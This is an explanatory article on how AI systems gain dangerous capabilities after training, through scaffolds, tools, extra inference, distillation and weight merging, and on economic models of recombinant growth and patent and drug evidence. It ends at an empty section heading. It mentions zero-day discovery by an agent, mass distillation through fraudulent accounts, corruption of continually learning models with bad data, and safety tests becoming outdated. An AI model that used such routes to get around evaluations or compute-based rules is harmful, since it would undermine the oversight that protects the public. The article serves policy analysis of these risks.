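# Dangerous AI capabilities gained by recombining existing models and tools

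## What counts as a gain without new training

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can become more capable after its developer has finished training it. Someone may connect it to a search engine, write a better program around it, let it compute for longer on each problem, or set several models to work on one task. These steps need far less hardware and money than a large training run, so many more people can take them. Most of the results are ordinary product improvements, but a few affect dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as finding software flaws for attack or helping to make a biological weapon. These gains particularly matter to governments and AI companies because they have built much of their safety practice around the model itself. Companies test a model before they release it, and several laws impose duties on developers based on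 how much computation they used to train it.

### From a bare model to an agent

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that turn input text into output text. During training, developers feed the model examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time the output is wrong. The main stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, for instance by rewarding correct answers. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

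Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all of a model's training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses a common estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Here, "base model" means the trained model as the developer leaves it, before anyone adds tools, a surrounding program or extra computing time. Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for the output of pre-training alone.

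Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Bengio and colleagues illustrate inference with a request to plan a trip, which can also show what each addition does. For example, a user might want three days in Vienna by rail for under 400 euros. The base model writes an itinerary from what it learned in training about geography, transport and food. The plan reads well, but the train times may be out of date and the prices may not add up, because the model can't look anything up.

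With more inference compute, the model can write out intermediate steps, total the prices, and revise the plan if it is over budget. It can also draft ten itineraries, and a selection step then keeps the best one. To get current information, the model still needs a tool, which is an outside program it can call, such as a timetable search or a calculator. Because a language model produces only text, an ordinary program called a scaffold, or a harness in many papers, carries out the call. The scaffold detects a search request in the model's output, runs the search, and pastes the result into the next prompt. It also stores notes on what the user has already settled and tries again when a page fails to load.

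When the model uses this loop to take a series of actions towards a goal (checking seats, comparing hotels, filling in the booking form, reading the confirmation), the model and scaffold together make an agent. *PostTrainBench* (2026), a test of AI agents, also describes the agents it tests as a software layer plus an underlying model. The agent can get the user a ticket, while the base model alone could only offer a plausible plan, even though the weights have not changed.

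### Where such gains come from

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that do not come from a better base model. Their paper, *Position*, from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, names three current sources of these gains.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. One example is Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). When it repeatedly combined its own candidate answers into better ones, it performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

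A systems gain comes from what people build around a model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds that coordinate several models, or from fine-tuning the model (giving it a short extra round of training) for a narrow use. Google's Big Sleep joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. But Goemans and colleagues write that most systems built on leading models do not meaningfully advance the frontier of capability.

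Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developers and testers lack, such as classified data on undisclosed software flaws. The evidence for this kind of gain is much thinner. The cases are hypothetical, and secrecy makes the size of the gain hard to estimate. To show that it could be large, Goemans and colleagues point to research in which specialised data improved performance by as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. In the survey they cite, by Davidson and colleagues, the specialised-data result of that size comes from fine-tuning on carefully cleaned mathematics and science papers. Those papers were not a restricted asset, and Davidson and colleagues call some of their own estimates for this result implausibly high.

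Goemans and colleagues add three sources that may matter later. Embodiment gives a model control of a physical body, such as a robot that turns spoken instructions into movement. Continual learning would let a model's weights change during use, so a model that passed its safety tests could drift afterwards, or a malicious user could corrupt it with bad data. Diffusion covers effects that emerge when many deployed systems interact. For example, trading agents in a financial market might set off a chain of failures that no test of a single model would reveal.

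These sources overlap in practice. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds around OpenAI's Codex agent on puzzle environments. Within each configuration of one test, scaffolds with higher average scores also had higher average inference costs. The extra computation may have produced the better scores, or agents that reached more levels may have cost more because they ran for longer. Either way, an observer cannot cleanly divide the improvement between systems gain and inference gain.

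Non-model gains come from changes made outside the model, but their size can still depend on how capable the model is. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) scored 28 models on scientific ideas with and without tools. Tools raised scores by 0.34 points on average, but they lowered scores by 0.18 for the weakest quarter of the models and raised them by 0.76 for the strongest quarter. Goemans and colleagues expect a similar pattern in complex systems, where gains can increase as the base model improves.

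### Recombination and its border with training

Recombination means getting a new capability by joining existing models, tools, data or scaffolds, without a large new training run. It overlaps heavily with non-model gain but is not identical to it. Letting a single model compute for longer doesn't join any components, so on its own it is an inference gain and only loosely recombination. Recombination and inference gains should be studied together because better scaffolds often also use more inference compute.

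The word "large" is the difficult part of the definition. A stricter rule would exclude every change to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) applies such a rule to what it calls inference-time enhancements, which leave the underlying model unchanged. The stricter rule is simple, but it would exclude changes to the weights that a modestly funded group can make. The amount of extra training matters more than whether the weights changed in determining who can obtain a capability and whether a count of training compute would reflect it.

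Gains from fine-tuning that takes little compute count here when someone uses it to adapt an existing model. Davidson and colleagues estimate that such fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Teaching one model to use a calculator, a search engine and three other tools took about 0.1%. AI agents can now attempt this work themselves. *PostTrainBench* gives each agent a base model, a target test and ten hours on one chip, then measures how much the agent improves the model.

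A percentage of the original training compute makes a poor boundary because the original runs have grown so much. One per cent of the GPT-4 estimate is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, about two thirds of what Davidson and colleagues give for the entire training of GPT-3. The fine-tuning on mathematics and science papers took about 10% of the original compute, so it falls outside the boundary. It used 1,024 specialised chips for 29 days, which is a large training run by most people's standards.

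**Distillation** trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.76% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and between 52% and 55% after fine-tuning on worked solutions from commercial models. Training on questions and answers without the working raised its score only to 3.43%. The working made much less difference on MATH, a harder test, where answers alone raised the score from about 1% to 11% and worked solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%.

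A small distillation run counts as recombination because it combines a teacher model's outputs with an existing student model's weights. It can give the student's owner a new capability, though the teacher already had it. Davidson and colleagues note that the method cannot improve the largest models, because it needs a better teacher. Distillation that forms part of a large training programme does not count as recombination. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, in order to improve their own models. Collection on that scale looks more like gathering training data than making a small adjustment to a finished product. Whether the distillation is small or part of a large programme, the student's training compute excludes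 the compute used to produce the teacher.

**Merging weights** combines the parameters of two models, for example by averaging them number by number. The two models usually descend from the same original. Merging produces new weights with almost no training computation. The strict rule would exclude it, but under the definition used here it is a very clear case of recombination, because it makes one model from two existing ones without a large training run.

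Reasoning models are harder to classify because their gains come from both new training and longer computation. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train these models to work through long chains of intermediate steps. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built from. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the reasoning model gained 6 percentage points at an equal length of output, and a further 28 from chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. On two other tests, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain.

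Ord's split is based on one pair of models and a guess about how they are related. Researchers at Epoch AI, using the same data, had estimated a split closer to half and half. Ord replies that their "no-thinking" version of the reasoning model still wrote out about twice as many intermediate steps as the older model, so it had some of the benefit of longer computation. Even by his figures, the 28 points depended on the training, because the training taught the model to use long reasoning productively.

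The developer's reinforcement learning should be excluded because it is training, but a user who later gives the finished model more time obtains an inference gain, which should count. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that the early reasoning models took only about 1.01 times the total training compute of the models they came from. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that the reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model used about as much compute as the pre-training. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI objects that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin, and adds that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast. A gain that needs thirty times the computation today may therefore not stay expensive for long.

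**Training inside a scaffold** is the hardest case to classify. In *OpenForgeRL*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained an open-weight model on office-style tasks, such as reading email and updating helpdesk tickets, while it ran in a scaffold called ZeroClaw. Its success rate rose by 13.5 points in ZeroClaw, and by 3.3 and 4.6 points in OpenClaw and Codex, two scaffolds not used in the training. The model had started much lower in those two. As a share of its starting score, the rise was 42% in ZeroClaw, 29% in OpenClaw and 38% in Codex, so a good part of what it learned carried over.

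According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in one fixed scaffold can come to depend on that scaffold's format for calling tools, the order in which it presents past steps, and its cues for when to reflect or stop. Developers now vary the scaffold during training to reduce this dependence, as *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) does with a family of deliberately minimal scaffolds. This only partly solves the problem. In *Harness-S* (2026), the trained model kept its advantage over models trained with rival methods in unfamiliar scaffolds, but it still scored lower there than in the one it was trained in.

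The experiment by Yu and colleagues used a few hundred tasks and eight chips, which is small enough to fall inside the definition. It was also a distillation, since the first round of training imitated a stronger model's successful attempts. When a large developer does the same thing at scale, it falls outside the definition. The add-on then becomes part of the next base model, so whether an analyst credits the improvement to "the model" or to "the scaffold" depends partly on when they look.

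### Large, sudden and dangerous

A gain after training can be large, sudden or dangerous without being the other two, but people who worry about these gains often don't separate the three claims.

The claim about the size of these gains has broad support, but the usual summary of it also covers gains from further training. Bengio and colleagues write that capability improvements have increasingly come from post-training techniques and from extra computation when a model is used. Their "post-training" includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by developers, so the statement does not measure recombination. A survey by Davidson and colleagues comes closer by converting individual enhancements into equivalent amounts of training compute, although several of these enhancements also involve fine-tuning.

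A large gain can also be gradual. In Ord's data, the reasoning model's 28-point gain builds up steadily as the length of its reasoning multiplies. Adding a missing tool is different, because a model without a debugger cannot run one at all. In that case, a small addition could in principle make a whole new task possible.

The trip planner improved greatly but is not dangerous. Davidson and colleagues distinguish improvements in general ability from improvements in a narrow but potentially dangerous domain. Their example of the second is an agent that connected GPT-4 to laboratory hardware and synthesised several substances. A gain can also raise risk without improving the best available system. Critics of the focus on non-model gains argue that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues accept that most of the impressive demonstrations used models at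 or near the frontier, but reply that when cheaper models become good enough, more people can reach a dangerous result, whatever happens at the frontier.

Three questions remain. How much dangerous capability comes from recombination rather than from large training runs? How fast can it accumulate, given that every new model, tool or scaffold can be combined with existing ones? And do rules that apply only above a certain amount of training compute fail to cover the resulting risk?

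## Growth models in which new ideas combine old ones

Economists trying to explain technological progress have worked on a general version of the question about pace since the 1990s. Some started from the observation that many inventions combine things that already exist. For example, *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) describes Gutenberg's printing press as a combination of movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press.

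If each invention can become a part of later ones, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of parts. If an inventor can include or leave out each part, 20 parts allow about a million combinations and 30 allow about a billion. Progress doesn't necessarily speed up as much, because most combinations are worthless and someone has to find the good ones. Economists' models yield anything from stagnation to explosive growth, depending on what they assume about the value of combinations and the cost of finding good ones.

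### Pairs of ideas

Martin Weitzman built an early growth model of this kind in *Recombinant Growth* (1998). He compared research to the work of an agricultural station that cross-pollinates existing plant varieties to get better ones. In the simplest version of the model, researchers combine ideas two at a time, and a share of the pairs prove useful. Each useful pair joins the stock of ideas, so researchers can pair it with every other idea in the next round. Testing a pair uses resources.

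Weitzman's example was Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison tried thousands of materials with the rest of the apparatus before one worked, and the bulb then became a component of desk lamps and headlights.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example that starts with 100 ideas, which researchers can combine into 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are viable, testing them all yields 49 new ideas and a stock of 149. Those 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, but researchers have already tested 4,950 of them, which leaves 6,076 new ones. The table continues the example, rounding the number of viable pairs down each time.

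| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Successes if researchers test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

Growth is modest for several rounds and then accelerates sharply. Each new idea can pair with roughly every idea in the stock, so the number of successes in each round is the previous round's number multiplied by about 1% of the average stock. That multiplier rises from 1.24 at first to 97 by round 6.

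The process can also die out under the same arithmetic. Suppose that only 0.1% of pairs were viable. The first 100 ideas would then yield 4 successes, which would create 406 new pairs, probably none of them viable. Recombination therefore becomes self-sustaining only if the stock of ideas is large enough, given the success rate.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* also describes a 2019 model by Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman, in which people combine objects at random and notice when the result is useful. Even without deliberate research, growth in their model also starts slowly and then becomes very rapid. They argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time, though the model can't explain why it began in Britain.

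### Where testing capacity binds

Now suppose that each test costs $1 million instead of being free. The output of the United States in 2020 was about $21 trillion, enough to pay for 21 million tests that year. Round 5 would cost about $1.6 trillion, less than a tenth of that output. Round 6 would need 153 million tests, about seven times as many as that output could pay for.

After that point, finding more pairs doesn't help, because researchers already have more than they can test. Progress then depends on how many tests they can pay for. Each success adds to income, and part of that income pays for more tests, so the economy can still grow at a steady exponential rate.

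Cheaper tests would delay the limit only slightly. If the cost of a test fell a hundredfold, to $10,000, the economy could pay for 2.1 billion tests and complete round 6. But that round would leave about 1.5 million ideas, and the next would have about 1.2 trillion new pairs to test.

Weitzman's main conclusion from this imbalance was that the ultimate limit to growth is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form", rather than our ability to generate them.

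### Weitzman's long-run growth rate

Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, sets out the equation behind this conclusion. Let H be the number of new combinations in a period and J the resources that researchers spend on them. Each combination succeeds with a probability π that depends on the resources available for it, J/H. The number of new ideas is then

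new ideas = H × π(J/H).

With no resources, the probability is zero. It rises as resources per combination increase, but each extra unit adds less than the one before.

While combinations are scarce, researchers can spend heavily on each one and bring the probability close to its maximum. Only more combinations would then speed up progress much. Later, combinations outnumber the resources, and J/H falls towards zero. In that region the curve is almost a straight line, so the probability is approximately e × J/H, where e is the slope of the curve at zero. Putting this into the equation gives

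new ideas ≈ H × e × J/H = e × J.

H cancels out. Each unit of spending yields e new ideas, whether the untested combinations number a million or a trillion.

Output grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that stock. If the stock doubles, there are about four times as many pairs but only about twice the output to test them with. Tsur and Zemel (2006) show in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* that output also falls behind the number of combinations when researchers combine more than two ideas at a time.

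Deriving the long-run growth rate then takes only a few steps. Suppose labour, L, is constant, and the economy spends a fixed share s of its output, Y, on research and a fixed share c on new capital. Output is a function F of two inputs, capital and the product AL, where A is the stock of ideas. F has constant returns to scale, so doubling both inputs doubles output.

On a steady path, capital and ideas grow at the same rate, g. Each year's new capital is c × Y, so the capital stock must be cY/g. Each year's new ideas are s × e × Y, so the stock of ideas must be seY/g. Putting both stocks into the production function gives Y = F(cY/g, seYL/g). Because of constant returns, Y/g can come outside the function, and the two Ys cancel:

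g = F(c, s × e × L).

This agrees with the result in Weitzman's paper, as Tsur and Zemel restate it. The growth rate depends on how much the economy invests, how many ideas a unit of research spending produces, and the production function, but not on the number of possible combinations. With a common production function where capital has an exponent of one third, doubling the share going to research would raise the growth rate by about 59% if the share going to capital stayed the same.

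Steady growth depends on e staying constant. If combining ideas gets harder as they become more complicated, and ideas matter enough for production, growth can halt. If it gets easier, for example because people invent better ways to find viable combinations, growth can become explosive. Weitzman identified conditions for each case, but one can't tell from the model alone which holds.

An economy can also stagnate because research isn't worth its cost. Weitzman fixed the share of output that goes to research, whereas Tsur and Zemel let society choose it. In their model, long-run growth is possible only if the return on capital along the growth path exceeds the rate at which households discount the future. The economy must also start with capital above a certain threshold, or it eventually stops growing, however many ideas it could combine. Economies that keep growing end up devoting a constant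 share of income to research, as Weitzman had assumed.

### The best of many draws

Weitzman counted useful ideas, but ideas also differ in how useful they are. The light bulb mattered because it was much better than the candle, and a light source that was no better would have added little. Jones therefore gives each combination of ideas, or "recipe", a productivity drawn at random from a probability distribution, and assumes that people use only the best recipe they have found. Progress then depends on how quickly the highest productivity among K recipes rises as K grows.

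Let T(x) be the probability that a single draw exceeds x. The best of the K draws is at or below x only when all of them are, which has probability (1 − T(x))^K. If x is chosen so that T(x) equals m/K, where m is any fixed number, this probability becomes (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows (e is about 2.718).

If Z is the best draw so far, K × T(Z) approaches a fixed probability distribution with an average of 1, and this limit doesn't depend on K or on the shape of the distribution the draws come from. Z therefore keeps rising until the chance that the next draw beats it is roughly 1/K. Similarly, after many days of temperature readings, the chance that today sets a new record is about one divided by the number of days, if the climate is stable and the days are independent.

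Setting K × T(Z) equal to 1, and so ignoring the random variation, gives the typical size of the best draw. The answer depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare:

- With an exponential tail, T(x) = e^(−θx), so Z = (log K)/θ, where log is the natural logarithm.
- With a Weibull tail, T(x) = e^(−x^β), so Z = (log K)^(1/β). A higher β means a thinner tail.
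- With a Pareto tail, T(x) = x^(−β), so Z = K^(1/β). This tail is thick, and extremely good draws are much more common.

The shape of the tail greatly affects how much extra draws improve the best one. Going from a thousand draws to a million raises the best draw from about 2.6 to 3.7 under a Weibull tail with β = 2, from about 6.9 to 13.8 under an exponential tail with θ = 1, and from about 32 to 1,000 under a Pareto tail with β = 2.

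In 1997 the economist Samuel Kortum used a similar model in which the number of draws grows exponentially, for instance because the number of researchers does. With a Pareto tail, productivity grows at a steady rate, equal to the growth rate of draws divided by β. With an exponential tail, it rises by only a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. Steady growth in Kortum's model therefore requires a Pareto tail, and Jones was uncomfortable with that assumption.

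Jones's alternative was recombination. If researchers have evaluated every recipe they can make from N ingredients, the number of draws is K = 2^N. The logarithm of K is N × log 2, so under an exponential tail the best draw is proportional to N. Ten ingredients give 1,024 recipes and a best draw of about 6.9 (again with θ = 1). Twenty give about a million recipes and a best draw of 13.9, and forty give about a trillion and 27.7. Each doubling of the ingredients doubles the best draw, even though the tail is thin. If N grows at a constant rate, productivity grows at that rate too. Under a Weibull tail, it grows at that rate divided by β.

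The results in the table depend heavily on how thick the distribution's tail is. A normal distribution behaves like a Weibull distribution with β = 2. The lognormal has a slightly thicker tail than the exponential, and the Gompertz, which demographers use to model life expectancy, has a much thinner one.

| Tail | Best of K draws rises in line with | Growth rate of the best draw if K grows exponentially | Growth rate of the best draw if K = 2^N and N grows exponentially |
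|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | K^(1/β) | Steady | Rises without limit |
| Lognormal | e^(√log K) | Falls towards zero | Rises without limit |
| Exponential | log K | Falls towards zero | Steady |
| Weibull | (log K)^(1/β) | Falls towards zero | Steady |
| Gompertz | log(log K) | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

Even with so many recipes, long-run growth in Jones's model comes from population growth. The number of ingredients grows exponentially because the population and the number of researchers do. If the population grows at rate n, the number of ingredients grows at rate λn/(1 − φ), where λ allows for duplicated work and φ captures whether earlier discoveries make new ingredients easier or harder to evaluate.

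With an exponential tail, the expected gap between the best recipe and the second best stays constant while the best keeps rising, so each improvement becomes smaller in percentage terms. Growth then requires a rapidly increasing number of small improvements, whereas a constant flow of larger ones is enough with a Pareto tail. Jones argues that the long rise in patent numbers fits the exponential tail better.

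### How well researchers can search

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, assume that each researcher can draw on only some of the world's ideas, and that this share shrinks as the stock of ideas grows. If the stock is A, a researcher can draw on A^φ ideas, where φ is between 0 and 1 (in this model φ measures access to knowledge). With φ = 0.5, a researcher can draw on 10 ideas out of 100 (10%) but only 100 out of 10,000 (1%).

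The accessible ideas allow Z = 2^(A^φ) combinations (Z now counts combinations). A researcher's discoveries are proportional to

(Z^q − 1)/q,

where q is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how readily a larger set of combinations turns into discoveries. As q approaches zero, the expression approaches log Z, which is proportional to the number of accessible ideas.

For example, suppose a researcher's accessible ideas increase from 10 to 20, so that the possible combinations increase from about a thousand to about a million. Discoveries then rise about a thousandfold if q is 1, 33-fold if q is 0.5, and only twofold if q is zero. Agrawal and colleagues relate the zero case to an inventor who starts from something that works and changes one component at a time, so the number of variations to try grows only in proportion to the number of components. A positive q corresponds to searching more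 of the possible combinations.

They assume that q falls towards zero as knowledge grows, because there are eventually too many combinations for any method to search. Long-run growth then settles at λn/(1 − φ), where n is population growth and λ again allows for duplicated work.

In this model, an AI tool that finds relevant papers improves access to knowledge, which raises φ and therefore the long-run growth rate. With λ = 1 and population growth of 1% a year, moving φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise long-run growth from 2% to 2.5%. A tool that predicts which combinations will work, such as software that screens possible drug molecules, raises q. Discoveries come faster for a time, but q then drifts back towards zero, and the long-run growth rate does not change.

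Agrawal and colleagues also let researchers pool their knowledge in teams. If two equal teams with no overlap in knowledge merge, they produce as much as they did separately when q is zero, and more when q is positive, because members can combine ideas from both teams. Better search tools therefore increase the benefit of working in larger groups.

The acceleration is temporary only if q returns to zero. If q stayed at any positive value, however small, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit. Agrawal and colleagues prefer to assume that q returns to zero, partly because this avoids unlimited acceleration, which they say would break any reasonable growth model. The steady growth in their model is therefore weak evidence against an explosion, since they chose an assumption that rules one out.

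The size of the search space supports the assumption more directly. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, around 10^80. No computer could check them one by one. But this doesn't prove that q must reach zero, because a good method of prediction could skip nearly all of them.

### Whether testing is free

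Weitzman's and Jones's models both produce steady growth, but they treat the testing of new combinations differently. In Weitzman's model, every test uses resources. Jones lets researchers learn the productivity of all 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients, although each researcher can take on only a limited number of new ingredients. With 40 ingredients, adding one more means evaluating another trillion recipes.

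If evaluating each draw has a real cost, the number of draws, K, can't grow faster than the budget for them. If the budget grows exponentially, K can too, but it can't grow as 2^N with N growing exponentially. The growth rate then falls towards zero under an exponential, Weibull or normal tail. For example, if results follow a standard normal distribution, a researcher needs about six draws on average to beat a previous best of 1, and more than three million to beat a previous best of 5.

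Reinvesting the gains doesn't prevent the slowdown. Suppose the population is constant and the testing budget is proportional to current productivity. Under an exponential tail, productivity rises only with the logarithm of the number of tests already done, so the budget also grows very slowly. As a result, productivity rises roughly with the logarithm of time. Weitzman's model avoids this slowdown because a given amount of spending always produces the same number of useful ideas, and each useful idea adds as much as any other.

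Jones anticipated the objection and offered several replies. Perhaps only good ideas take time to evaluate, and people can discard bad ones, such as chicken ice cream, at a glance. Chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining the billions of positions that a computer does. Jones also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who said that useless combinations never even came to mind in his own work. In a simple version of the model, the number of recipes that beat the current best grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher has a constant number of improvements to work on. Jones adds that research teams have become larger, perhaps because evaluating the best recipes takes more people.

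These replies make it plausible that inventors ignore most bad combinations, but they fit poorly with Jones's assumption that the productivity of each recipe is an independent draw. A grandmaster can dismiss a line of play because similar lines have failed before, whereas under this assumption inventors can learn nothing about a recipe from the failure of a similar one. If experience helps people to screen recipes, the recipes' productivities must be related, and the calculation for independent draws no longer applies exactly. Jones expects the result to hold if this relationship weakens quickly as recipes become less similar, but leaves that case for later work.

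Bardhi and Callander, in *Recombinant Search*, model search in which ideas are related and researchers use past results to predict how new ideas will perform. These predictions generally require taking into account every idea already explored, although derivative research, which builds on earlier work, makes prediction easier.

Cheaper screening would still help, but only to a limited extent if researchers had to screen every recipe. Each additional ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so halving the cost of screening a recipe lets the same budget cover just one more ingredient, and a millionfold reduction lets it cover about 20 more. To keep up with a growing set of ingredients, researchers would need a way to rule out whole groups of recipes without examining each one.

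## What past inventions show, and what the models predict for AI

The growth models assume that inventors make new things from old parts, but the parts in these models are abstract. To check the assumption, researchers need a field where they can list the parts of each invention and tell which are new. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, found such a field in drug development and notes that direct evidence on the assumption is scarce.

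### Drugs as combinations of chemical groups

A small-molecule drug consists of a carbon backbone and several functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule reacts and what it binds to in the body. Acetaminophen, the painkiller in Tylenol, has a benzene ring as its backbone and two functional groups, an amide and a hydroxyl. Chemists often keep a backbone and replace the groups attached to it, so it makes sense to treat the groups as ingredients.

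Teng studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs that 310 firms patented between 1990 and 2010, using a standard algorithm to split each drug into its functional groups, 1,044 in all. A drug counts as novel if it has a group that no earlier drug in the market had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups are known but the firm had not used that set before. The rest are refinements, which reuse one of the firm's existing sets.

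Recombinations made up 79% of the drugs and novel drugs 13%. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of recombinations rose from 68% to 82%, while the novel share fell from 20% to 8%. The 79% includes any set that is new to the firm, even if its rivals already know it. If the set has to be new to the whole market, the share falls to 65%.

These are shares of drugs, which may differ from shares of progress. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, stock market investors valued those with a new group about 63% more highly than recombinations of a firm's own groups. The data also leave out most failures. Firms may screen millions of molecules to find a few worth patenting, so we can't use patented drugs to estimate the fraction of combinations that work, which is an input to Weitzman's model.

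The number of new drugs stayed close to 650 a year throughout the period. The average drug had about five functional groups, and 1,044 groups allow about 10 trillion sets of five. The flat output therefore fits Weitzman's view that testing capacity limits progress more than the supply of combinations does, although steady demand for allergy drugs could also explain it.

Teng also fitted a growth model to the data and ran it with recombination switched off. Growth fell by about 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run. The short-run fall follows almost directly from the data, because roughly 80% of new products in the model come from recombination. The long-run result depends on the assumption that as firms discover more groups, a firm looking for a new one becomes more likely to find one that another firm already has. Truly new groups therefore eventually run out. The model makes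 no similar assumption about combinations, so recombination can sustain growth forever. The results are good evidence that this industry relies heavily on recombination, but weaker evidence that recombination could sustain growth indefinitely.

### Two centuries of patents

Drugs might be unusual, since chemistry is combinatorial by nature. *Invention as a combinatorial process* (Youn, Strumsky and colleagues, 2015) covers all US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label each invention with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, including one for superconductors in measuring devices. The paper treats the codes as ingredients and each patent's set of codes as a combination.

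New codes appeared about as fast as patents until around 1870 and then slowed sharply, but new combinations of codes did not slow. Over the whole period, about 60% of patents introduced a combination that no earlier patent had used. Inventions also became more complex, with single-code patents falling from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12%.

The steady 60% shows that inventors hadn't begun to run short of untried combinations after two centuries. It can't tell us whether recombination is explosive. Each patent has only one set of codes and can add at most one new combination, so the count of combinations could never have grown faster than the count of patents, however many combinations were possible. The figure also doesn't show whether the later combinations were as useful as the earlier ones, and Youn and colleagues say that their study doesn't address the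 quality of inventions.

Inventors who picked combinations at random would almost never pick the same one twice, so the 40% figure shows that they return to promising areas on purpose. This supports Jones's suggestion that people ignore most bad combinations without testing them. Inventors also often stay within one broad class of technology. In about half of recent patents with several codes, all the codes come from the same class.

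### Circuits built from circuits

In a simulation, researchers can watch every attempt, including the failures. *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004) describes a program that invented logic circuits, which turn input bits into output bits. The program usually started with one elementary gate. At each step it wired together up to 12 components at random and compared the result with a list of useful functions, such as adding two numbers. It kept the new circuit as a component for later circuits if it came closer to one of those functions than any earlier circuit, or did the same job with fewer gates.

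Within 250,000 steps, the program found circuits that add two four-bit numbers. With a shorter list of goals that led towards addition, it found an eight-bit adder within 64,000 steps. That adder computes one of more than 10^177,554 possible functions with the same number of inputs and outputs, so random wiring from scratch would practically never have found it.

The program succeeded because it could build on simpler circuits. When Arthur and Polak removed one intermediate goal, a circuit that adds two bits and a carried bit, the program couldn't find even a two-bit adder in a million steps. Progress was slow at first, then came in clusters after the program found a component with many uses. Some inventions reduced the number of circuits in use, because a better circuit could make an old one and its components unnecessary.

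The simulation supports the idea that the available parts determine which inventions are within reach. It is much less informative about the difficulty of testing, because a computer could check each circuit exactly and with almost no effort. It also used a fixed list of needs, which real inventors don't work from. Stepping stones helped less when Arthur and Polak replaced the orderly goals with random functions, so the result depends on tasks that share some structure.

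### How well the theory fits AI systems

In AI, the ingredients are models, tools, scaffolds and datasets. A combination is a complete system, such as a model in a scaffold with access to a web browser and a company's internal documents. The cost of processing is the cost of building that system and running it on enough tasks to see whether it works.

Suppose a developer can choose one of 10 models, one of 10 scaffolds and one of 5 datasets, and can include or leave out each of 10 tools. That gives 512,000 possible systems. If each costs $10 to test, testing them all costs about $5.1 million. If the price per test fell 13-fold, the total would drop to about $390,000, but adding four more tools would raise it back above $5.1 million, because each tool doubles the number of systems.

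The growth models fit AI systems imperfectly in several ways. Jones treats combinations as independent draws, but two AI systems that differ by one tool will usually perform similarly. This lets a developer skip whole groups of bad systems, but it also makes half a million similar systems much less likely to include a surprise than half a million independent draws.

New base models cause a bigger problem. In Jones's model, a new ingredient adds recipes without changing the value of the old ones, but putting a new base model into existing AI systems changes the value of all of them at once. The results of *AgentIdeaBench*, where tools helped strong models and slightly hurt weak ones, suggest that some systems that failed before may now work. Others may get worse because the new model is suited to a different scaffold. Old test results therefore go out of date, including those that seemed to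 show a system was safe.

Ingredients can also fall out of use. When developers train a model inside a scaffold, the next model may no longer need that scaffold, much as old circuits dropped out of use in Arthur and Polak's simulation. The stock of ideas never shrinks in Weitzman's model, but Teng allows for losses and estimates that firms stopped using a given functional group at a rate of about 15% a year. The rate for scaffolds could well be higher.

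### A rough calculation of pace

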